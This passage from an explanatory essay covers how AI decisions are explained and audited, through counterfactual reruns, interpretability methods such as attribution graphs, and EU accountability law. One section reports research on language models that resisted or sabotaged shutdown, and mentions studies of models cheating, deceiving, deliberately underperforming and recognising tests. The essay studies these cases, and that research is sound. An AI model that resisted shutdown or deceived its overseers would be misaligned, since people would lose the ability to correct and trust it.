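*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to help students. It takes a student's essay, recovers noise that would have made a language model write it, and reuses that noise with a prompt asking for a higher-scoring version. A multiplier on the noise controls how close the new essay stays to the old one. On a set of school summaries, a measure of agreement between the requested and judged scores reached 0.67, compared with 0.33 for the best of three other methods. This is promising as a teaching aid, but it doesn't show what the student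 would have written, because students don't write by sampling from a language model and the experimenters choose how similar the two essays will be.

### An explanation found by editing a prompt

People who study language models' behaviour mostly edit the prompt and run the model many times with fresh noise. Research on shutdown resistance is an example. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotage a mechanism for shutting them down, which raised the question of whether they have a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published the same year, tested a simpler explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions.

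In the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro works through a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command, and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a message that the next fetch will shut down the machine, so obeying means never submitting the answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch.

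| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clarification that the shutdown instruction takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| The same clarification, and a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

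The fourth version is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because such a drive should have been clearest there. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning fitted the simpler explanation too, because whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress.

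The increase from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because the researchers changed two things at once. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action, apparently to accept the shutdown, and their strict measure counted this as a failure. So the clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep fetching. Some of the improvement may come from explaining how to comply rather than from clarifying which instruction took priority.

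Palisade also tried clarifying the instructions, but with less success. The most explicit prompt in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts it had written. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where an operator's standing instructions go, than when it came from the user.

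These results establish that wording has a large effect, but they are weaker evidence that ambiguity is the whole cause, since Palisade's sentence is hardly ambiguous. A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model may work out that being shut down would prevent it from reaching its goal, resist for that reason, and still obey an explicit order. In that case, an order that stops the behaviour shows only that it outweighed the model's reason for resisting. A defender of the study replied that wanting to finish one assigned task is enough to explain the results, which neither require nor exclude a general tendency towards self-preservation. The defender is right about this experiment, but the critic is concerned with what models will do when nobody has thought to give the order, and adding the order to the input cannot show that.

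Later investigations follow a similar method. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026) examined cases in which models reported wrongdoing, cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed. It recommends reading a model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then testing them with careful changes to the prompt or the environment. Its evidence against self-preservation came from the model R1. Results on o3 agreed, but they are less certain because o3's full reasoning is hidden.

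In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the process with CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in the wild and explains it by editing prompts. They also gave other AI agents tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked them to predict the results of these experiments. These agents did no better than agents given only the transcript, which favours experiments over those particular tools.

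### Changing one input without the others

An applicant's postcode is linked to her street, her house price and the addresses in her credit file. An auditor who changes only the postcode creates an application that no real person would send. The result shows how the model responds to the postcode field, but not what would have happened if the applicant had lived elsewhere.

Chatzi and colleagues separated these two questions in a small study of bias. They had models invent census records that listed each person's sex before their marital status, occupation and income. To measure the direct effect of sex on income, they changed the sex and kept every other attribute before income the same. To measure the total effect, they let the model regenerate the attributes in between, using the same noise. With Llama 3 8B, most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when their sex was changed to male,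 and the total effect varied more than the direct one. The original records did not reveal this, because the median incomes of men and women were identical.

Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent. They argue that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data, and that a mistake often affects only one field. If the credit file wrongly lists a default, deleting that entry is the right change. They add that requiring a bank to model how all an applicant's circumstances depend on one another would be very difficult and perhaps irrelevant. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but it is less convincing when they serve as advice, because an applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income may also have to move house and will have spent less time with her employer.

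An edit to a text can also change more than the experimenter intended. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations and replaced the model's own earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Across 2,973 conversations, performance rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The replacement also shortened the conversations, so on a smaller set the researchers repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was nearly the same, 0.068 against 0.069, so length does not explain it.

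They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. With about six attempts per conversation, some conversations would have improved by luck, so they also reran a subset without edits and found that the edits helped more than ordinary variation could explain. They acknowledge that the test was still artificial because the user's later messages stayed as recorded, although a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

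### Which change to report

With the original noise, the loan is approved only if the logit for "approve" leads by more than 0.8 instead of 0.4. The new postcode produces that lead, and an extra £3,000 of income or the removal of an old default might too. Each gives a true statement that "if this had been different, you would have got the loan", and the bank could choose to mention only the income.

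Wachter and colleagues propose reporting the smallest change to the input that would alter the result, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score. One Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28 had a below-average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, the smallest change that gave an average prediction made the student white, with a test score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. After they adjusted for how much each quantity normally varies, the smallest change made the student white, with a test score of 33.5 and the same grades. Before they restricted race to the two values in the data, the method had also produced a race value of −0.3.

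"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" recommends giving people several counterfactuals rather than one. It also points out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A bank could therefore give every applicant a true explanation and never reveal that it relies on postcodes. The best protection is to let someone other than the bank choose which changes to test, and that person will need the log and a way to run the model.

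### When a changed situation looks like a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in an experiment. Google DeepMind's researchers used Gemini to classify its own reasoning, and people checked a sample. Gemini had considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning. The researchers give no figure for the runs in which it complied, so these results don't show that suspicion caused the resistance, but they make it doubtful that the model was responding as it would to a real shutdown.

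*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), which draws on more than 20 such environments, warns that these environments can easily become contrived and recommends ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion before drawing conclusions about motives. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) proposes another approach, telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will watch its progress closely. If the model then misbehaves less, that would be evidence that it knows the researchers would object, but it could also have read the announcement as an instruction to be careful.

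Input logs address this problem better than invented scenarios do. When an auditor replays a real application with one detail changed, the model receives almost exactly what it received for the real decision, so the input contains no more signs of a test than the original did. This works only if the changed detail fits the rest of the file. If the auditor swaps in a postcode from the other end of the country but leaves the applicant's old street name, the mismatch could suggest a test or fraud, and the model might decline the application for that reason.

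## The view that explanation requires the model's internal workings

Suppose the auditor's exact reruns show that changing the postcode changes the loan decision. She still doesn't know how the model turned the postcode into a lower score for "approve". It may have treated the postcode as a sign of low income, flood risk or the applicant's ethnicity, and the same change in the logits is consistent with all three. On the view that explanation requires the model's internal workings, she hasn't explained the decision until she can describe how the model computed that score from the postcode.

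A correct description of the mechanism would be useful in practice because it would also predict what the model does with untested applications, while reruns cover only the changes somebody thought to try. Investigators of the Tempe crash had such a description only for the part of Uber's software that followed written rules.

### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

Many neuroscientists expect that fuller recordings of the brain will lead them to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this expectation on a processor that engineers already understand, the one in the Apple I and the early Atari games console. Their simulation reproduced the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They started three games on it (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and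 Pitfall) and analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods.

An engineering student can explain how this chip works, but none of the methods led to that explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

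In one test, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. All three games failed with 1,560 of the transistors, and exactly one game failed with 186 others. Those 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only one of the games depended on while starting. The test was a counterfactual rerun on a perfect replay, and each result was true, but the obvious reading, that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors", was wrong.

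The other methods did little better.

| Method | What it found | Why that was not an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into types by their connections | Several types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The transistors shown as examples do not directly control brightness |
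| Looking for rhythms in regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | They are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all the transistors with six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | They reveal little about how the chip processes information |

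Jonas and Kording blame the methods and don't conclude that the chip is impossible to understand. They had recorded only the start of each game and hadn't chosen which instructions the chip ran. They think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also think someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Researchers who study language models have more control because they can write any prompt, but they have no textbook that lists a model's parts.

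The chip has a short explanation because engineers designed it, but a trained network may not have one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that a programmer can define an image-recognition network in under 100 lines of code, read all its weights and compute every internal value, and still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They link understanding to compression. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. In their view, most of what a capable network contains comes from a complicated world, so no short description of the network could perform the same task.

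This is a good argument against expecting to understand a whole model, but a weaker one against expecting to explain a single decision. A model may contain thousands of facts about lending even though a particular refusal depended on three or four of them.

### Recomputing the inside of a model

Interpretability researchers study activations, the values a network's internal parts take as it processes a text. Deterministic replay is valuable to them because anyone with the weights and the recorded tokens can compute the activations later. They don't need the random draws, because the log contains the tokens the sampler chose. For example, an auditor can feed a loan application and the model's reply back through the network and read off any activation, with small numerical differences if her serving stack isn't the original one.

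Replay saves a great deal of storage because the model's internal values don't have to be logged. In a model with 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 two-byte values per token, those values would take up about 1.3 megabytes per token.

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

A record of a 10,000-token run would take about 13 GB. That is over 300,000 times the size of the text, which takes about 40 kB at roughly four characters per token. The 13 GB figure excludes the values computed inside each layer, so a complete record would be larger.

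The essay *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* proposes recording agents' internal states along with their inputs. It recommends storing only a few activations and recomputing the rest. The recorder would have four levels of detail. The lowest stores identifiers, the model version and the results of safety checks. The next adds a summary of active features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can often label with a concept. The third adds statistics about each token's activations, and the highest stores the activations in full. If a safety check detected an attempt to reach sensitive data, for example, the recorder would switch to the highest level for the next few steps.

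A trigger like this may come too late, because the model may have selected the action several steps earlier. Anyone who still has the weights can recompute those steps, so full storage is most useful when no one will be able to, for example when a provider is about to retire a model. A bank that rents its model can neither store the model's internal states nor recompute them.

Summaries of features are already useful for searching large collections of records. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the safety report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Such a search can help a reader find records to examine. The flight-recorder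 essay makes the larger claim that its proposed record would capture why an agent acted. The microprocessor study is evidence against that claim, because Jonas and Kording had the processor's complete internal state at every moment and still had to work out what it meant.

### Tracing one output with an attribution graph

An attribution graph is an attempt to work out what the activations mean for a single output. It is a diagram of the features that led to one token, with arrows for their effects on each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the version described here at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They build a graph in seven steps.

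1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the model. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so this network, called a transcoder, learns to reproduce the combined output of the model's neurons from a larger set of features. The training penalises it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
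2. They substitute the transcoder for the neurons, which gives a replacement model that is easier to read. It is only an approximation. For a small test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.
3. They correct the replacement for the one prompt under study. Wherever its values differ from the original's, they add the difference as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
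4. They calculate the arrows. The effect of a feature *s* on a later feature or output *t* is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, A = a × w.
5. They remove everything that has little influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes to a tenth while the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
6. They read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with similar roles.
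7. They return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the loan case, suppose a feature for "old default" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.2 to the output "decline". Its arrow has a value of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so 0.6 of the 1.6 logit for "decline" came directly from that feature. Because the third step holds everything else fixed, the values of the arrows into a node add up.

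In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

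The method's last step is a counterfactual rerun with the change made inside the model instead of in the input, so the third view relies on the same kind of experiment as the second. The difference is that Lindsey and colleagues predicted what each change would do before making it, and fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues reported "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the loan case, the graph would not show why the model attended to the old default and not to the five years of regular payments after it. Later versions of the graphs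 fill part of this gap.

The graphs can also misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal changes to the corrected replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. They warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong has little evidence that the model is safe.

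Reading a graph was also slow. Anthropic reported that it took hours even for short prompts. Much of the progress in 2026 has been in automating that work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave descriptions of the features to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and had it group them, at a cost of about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small model with public weights, using 100 questions like the one about Dallas. For 97 of them, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and boosting it made the right answer more likely.

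That success rate is not comparable with the earlier figure of a quarter, because Patel and colleagues chose questions whose mechanism researchers already knew and looked for one expected step. Their other experiment was closer to an open investigation. They made graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when Gemma continued a sentence about a highway with "Fork", before any mention of water. Given more text, Gemma went on to name a river. For arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the mechanism that earlier studies had found.

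Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process and studied a case closer to one an investigator might face, in which a prompt gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. They identified groups of neurons responsible for the advice and could change the output by adjusting them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the graphs to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

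Developers have also tried these tools on their leading models. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and other interpretability methods in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Outsiders can do similar work only on models whose weights are public. Anthropic released free software for this in 2025. If a bank uses a provider's closed model to refuse an application, the applicant can get an attribution graph of that decision only if the provider makes one.

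### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even with unlimited access, an investigator may find several explanations that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR from simpler operations by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

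The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found matches for both, in 159 places altogether. Most of these explanations contradict each other about what the network computes or where.

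Analysts can disagree about how a language model works. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent people with the same model and the same software would report the same finding. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". To find the circuit behind this behaviour, an analyst has to choose, among other things, how to switch off a component, how to measure the damage, and how much of the network to keep. Mahale took options for seven such choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

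The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. Two analysts who each chose a specification at random would agree on the first statement 17% of the time, on the second 8% of the time and on one of the other seven 2% of the time, or about 27% in total.

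That headline figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had just ten of a possible 32,491 connections, and these gave the right answer in only about half of the examples, so a careful analyst might reject them. The largest circuits always led to the same statement, but random circuits of that size would have done so too. Among circuits with 20 to 2,000 connections, 34% to 58% of pairs still led to different statements. When Mahale dropped the circuit's size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore does better than chance, but more than a quarter of pairs still differ on which part of the model is responsible.

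Mahale proposes that a company should file such an explanation with a regulator only if most of the defensible specifications support it, with 80% as the loosest standard. The leading statement, at 41.1%, falls well short. Even a stable explanation could be wrong, because evidence can be perfectly repeatable and still track the wrong thing, as he points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

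Mahale studied an older method than attribution graphs, on one small model and one task, but attribution graphs also depend on researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's counterpart to "Zagreb: Croatia". One produced a graph with a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, and the other merged them into a single step. The researchers prefer the shorter graph because it is easier to read, but acknowledge that it hides an interaction in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce each other.

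### How interpretability researchers reply

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe an exchange in which critics argued that a method could misrepresent a model's mechanism, and defenders answered that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

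This answer is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving harmful medical advice, but it is less reassuring for the loan applicant. If the model used her postcode as a sign of ethnicity according to one account and as a sign of flood risk according to another, the bank could choose the account that suits it. She would need a test for which the two accounts imply different results.

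Such tests are easier to find for a language model than for an XOR network, which has only four possible inputs. An auditor could, for example, try postcodes with the same ethnic mix but different flood risks. Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four operations, which gives some support to the idea that more varied demands reduce the number of valid explanations. Larger networks had more, however, and a network trained on handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

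Different circuits might also be the same mechanism described in different ways. Mahale tested this by checking whether his circuits succeeded and failed on the same examples. They agreed barely more often than chance would predict, given how often each was right (0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence against the idea, at least for these circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues' results suggest another reason for the disagreement. They found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, as in the Dallas example, so two analysts who describe different parts of the computation can both be right. If so, it is a mistake to expect one mechanism per decision, and an accurate report on the loan would list several routes to "decline" and estimate how much each contributed.

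### Why the weights are as they are

A complete account of how the model gets from "old default" to "decline" would not explain why it makes that connection. The explanation depends on its training, which happened before the application arrived, so no log of the decision can contain it. The model may have learned the connection from general text about lending, or the bank may have trained it further on past decisions by loan officers who refused anyone with a default. The applicant might object to the second history even if both produced the same mechanism.

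Lillicrap and Kording think that training is easier to understand. A few equations describe a network's goal and the rule for updating its weights, and engineers can use them to predict the effects of changing the training. The equations explain how such networks arise in general. To learn why one network links old defaults to refusals, an investigator also needs the training data, the order in which they were used, and preferably copies of the weights saved during training.

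Copies of a model saved during training can reveal events that the final weights don't. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to handle new ones. Someone with only the finished network would not know that it had ever worked by memorising.

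Training records also help researchers interpret what they find inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have odd habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph showed a weak route through features connected with the model's general tendency to please its graders, and stronger routes from ordinary cooking features straight to "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues knew that the training had rewarded this habit, so they could interpret the stronger routes as a direct result of that training.

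Data attribution tries to trace an output back to particular training examples. In principle, this can be done by removing some examples, retraining the model, and comparing the outputs. If the bank retrained without one branch's decisions and the logit for "decline" fell from 1.6 to 1.1, those decisions had contributed 0.5. This is a counterfactual rerun of the training rather than of the decision, and it needs the same precautions against chance because training also uses random draws.

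Training a large model even twice is usually too expensive, so researchers use its weights to estimate the effect of removing training examples. These estimates can mislead, and so can exact answers about single examples. If the model learned the same pattern from a thousand past decisions, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and a list of the most influential single examples could miss the pattern entirely. An investigator therefore has to suspect a cause before she starts, so that she can choose which group of examples to remove, such as one branch's decisions or every refusal based on an old default.

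## The view that accountability depends on rules, reasons and responsible people

Suppose the investigator replays the refusal exactly, shows that a default from six years ago made the difference, traces its effect through the model, and identifies the past decisions that trained the model to react that way. The applicant accepts all of this but still asks whether the bank was entitled to refuse her over a default that old.

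On the fourth view, accountability means answering questions like hers, which requires rules, reasons and a person who will defend the decision. A causal reconstruction isn't sufficient for that, because it may show exactly how the bank reached a decision it should not have made. It isn't necessary either, because the bank can sometimes justify a decision without knowing how the model produced it.

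### Reproducible and still wrong

A perfect replay repeats every mistake in its inputs. If the credit bureau attached someone else's default to the applicant's file, the rerun will use the same false entry and decline the application again. If the bank instructed the model to treat certain neighbourhoods as bad risks, the rerun will follow that instruction too.

A dishonest bank could use replay to make an unfair decision look sound. In the loan case, the agent declines the application in about four runs out of ten. An employee who wanted to refuse the applicant could run her application with ten different seeds and log only a run that produced "decline". There is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten would do so. An auditor could later replay the logged run without finding anything wrong.

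The bank may also be able to justify a refusal that nobody can reconstruct. Suppose its published policy is to refuse any loan the applicant can't afford. The applicant can afford £310 a month, and the repayments would be £400. If those figures are right, the policy required a refusal whatever happened inside the model, and a loan officer can confirm that in a minute. Courts judge most human decisions this way, by checking the facts and the reasons, because nobody can replay a person's thinking.

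This works for rules about facts and figures, but some rules are about causes, such as a ban on refusing people because of their ethnicity. Even if the refusal fits the affordability policy, the agent might have approved a white applicant with the same figures. To find out, someone has to change the input and run the agent again, so the fourth view still needs some causal evidence.

### Committing to a rule in advance

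In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, worked out how an organisation could prove that it followed its own rules. They argued against the common demand that organisations publish their source code. Even someone who could predict a program's behaviour from its published code couldn't tell whether the organisation ran that code. Publishing code can also do harm, for example by showing tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

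Their basic standard is procedural regularity, which has four requirements:

- The organisation applies the same rule to everyone.
- It fixes the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, so it can't tailor the rule to a particular person.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs could compute the same decision again.
- If the decision uses random draws, no interested party controls them.

The bank can prove that it fixed its rule in advance without revealing it. It takes the file containing the rule, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

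c = H(rule, r)

Publishing *c* doesn't reveal the rule, because the random number stops outsiders from hashing likely rules and looking for a match. The bank can't change the rule afterwards, since it would have to find a different rule and number with the same hash. If a court later demands the rule and the number, it can recompute *c* and compare the result with the published value.

The bank can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied the secret rule to a particular applicant. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She hides them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and a friend tells her whether she swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If he were guessing, he would have only about a one-in-a-million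 chance of being right every time, so she becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red. The bank would need to prove that the rule behind *c* gives "decline" for this application.

The requirement about random draws prevents the trick with ten seeds. The bank commits to a secret number before the application arrives, and a public source, such as a lottery draw, supplies another number afterwards. A program computes the seed from both numbers and the application's reference number, so the bank can't choose the seed.

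Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which selects would-be immigrants at random. In 2011 the State Department annulled a draw because a software error had favoured people who applied in the first two days. Rerunning the faulty program with the same entries and seed would presumably have picked the same winners.

These methods suit rules that a person has written. For the loan agent, the bank would have to commit to the model's weights, its instructions and the sampler's settings. A proof could show that the bank used the same model for every applicant, but inspecting the committed file wouldn't reveal whether that model penalises people for their ethnicity. Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as a minimum and discuss discrimination separately.

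Producing such a proof for a large model also takes far more computation than running the model, and a bank that rents its model can't commit to weights it doesn't have. Because the standard depends on reproducible decisions, it has the same difficulties as deterministic replay. If the same weights and random draws can give different outputs on different hardware, an honest bank could fail the check.

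### Records of the people who built and approved it

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll extended the demand from the decision to the whole system. Traceability, in his sense, requires records of how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose. The aim is to connect what the machine did to the choices and understanding of the people behind it.

In the loan case, a low enough temperature would have produced an approval. An input log records that the temperature was 1, but not who chose that setting, whether they knew it made some loan decisions depend on chance, or who approved the agent for use anyway. Those facts matter more for responsibility than the noise values do, and the bank can record them without any special technology.

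A responsible person also needs real authority. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that companies offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, the decisions they can make, the events that trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is a better test, but a bank could pass most of it even if its reviewer had thirty seconds per application and confirmed every refusal. An auditor would also want to know how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent.

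### What the EU's Court of Justice requires of an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important automated decision about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's credit standing insufficient.

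The Court held that a company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). A full trace of a deterministic replay, with every activation and random draw, would describe every step, so it could be accurate and still fail to meet the duty. So could an attribution graph that only a specialist can read.

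Instead, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The person should be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court accepted that it may be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the bank tells the loan applicant that she would have got the loan without the old default, she can check whether the default is hers and dispute it if it isn't. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation.

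The words "actually applied" make such an explanation a factual claim. If a bank picks a plausible reason from its lending policy without checking whether the agent followed that policy, it hasn't explained the procedure it applied. The bank can tell the applicant in one sentence that the default made the difference, but to say so truthfully, it must have tested the change on the system that made the decision.

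If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Kroll and colleagues' proofs have a similar aim, to assure the applicant about a rule she can't see, but with a zero-knowledge proof the authority wouldn't see the rule either. The Court's solution requires people to trust the authority, but a competent authority can also judge whether the rule is lawful, which a proof of procedural regularity can't show.

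### Logs and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains separate duties to keep records and to give explanations. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Most of the Act's duties fall on either the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, or the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Application date for Annex III systems |
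|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | Investigate serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
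| 86 | Explain individual decisions to the people affected | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

All six articles were originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It did not change the general application date, which governs Articles 73 and 86 in a different chapter.

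As Mahale points out, this leaves a gap of about sixteen months. People have a right to an explanation of a credit decision, but the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to keep the record that the explanation would be based on. National authorities' right to demand a system's logs also starts in December 2027.

The right to an explanation may be weaker during this period than the dates suggest. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. A bank could argue that this exempts it from Article 86 as well as from the logging duties. The argument isn't obviously right, since it would leave almost nobody with a right that the legislators chose not to postpone,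 but a court would have to settle it.

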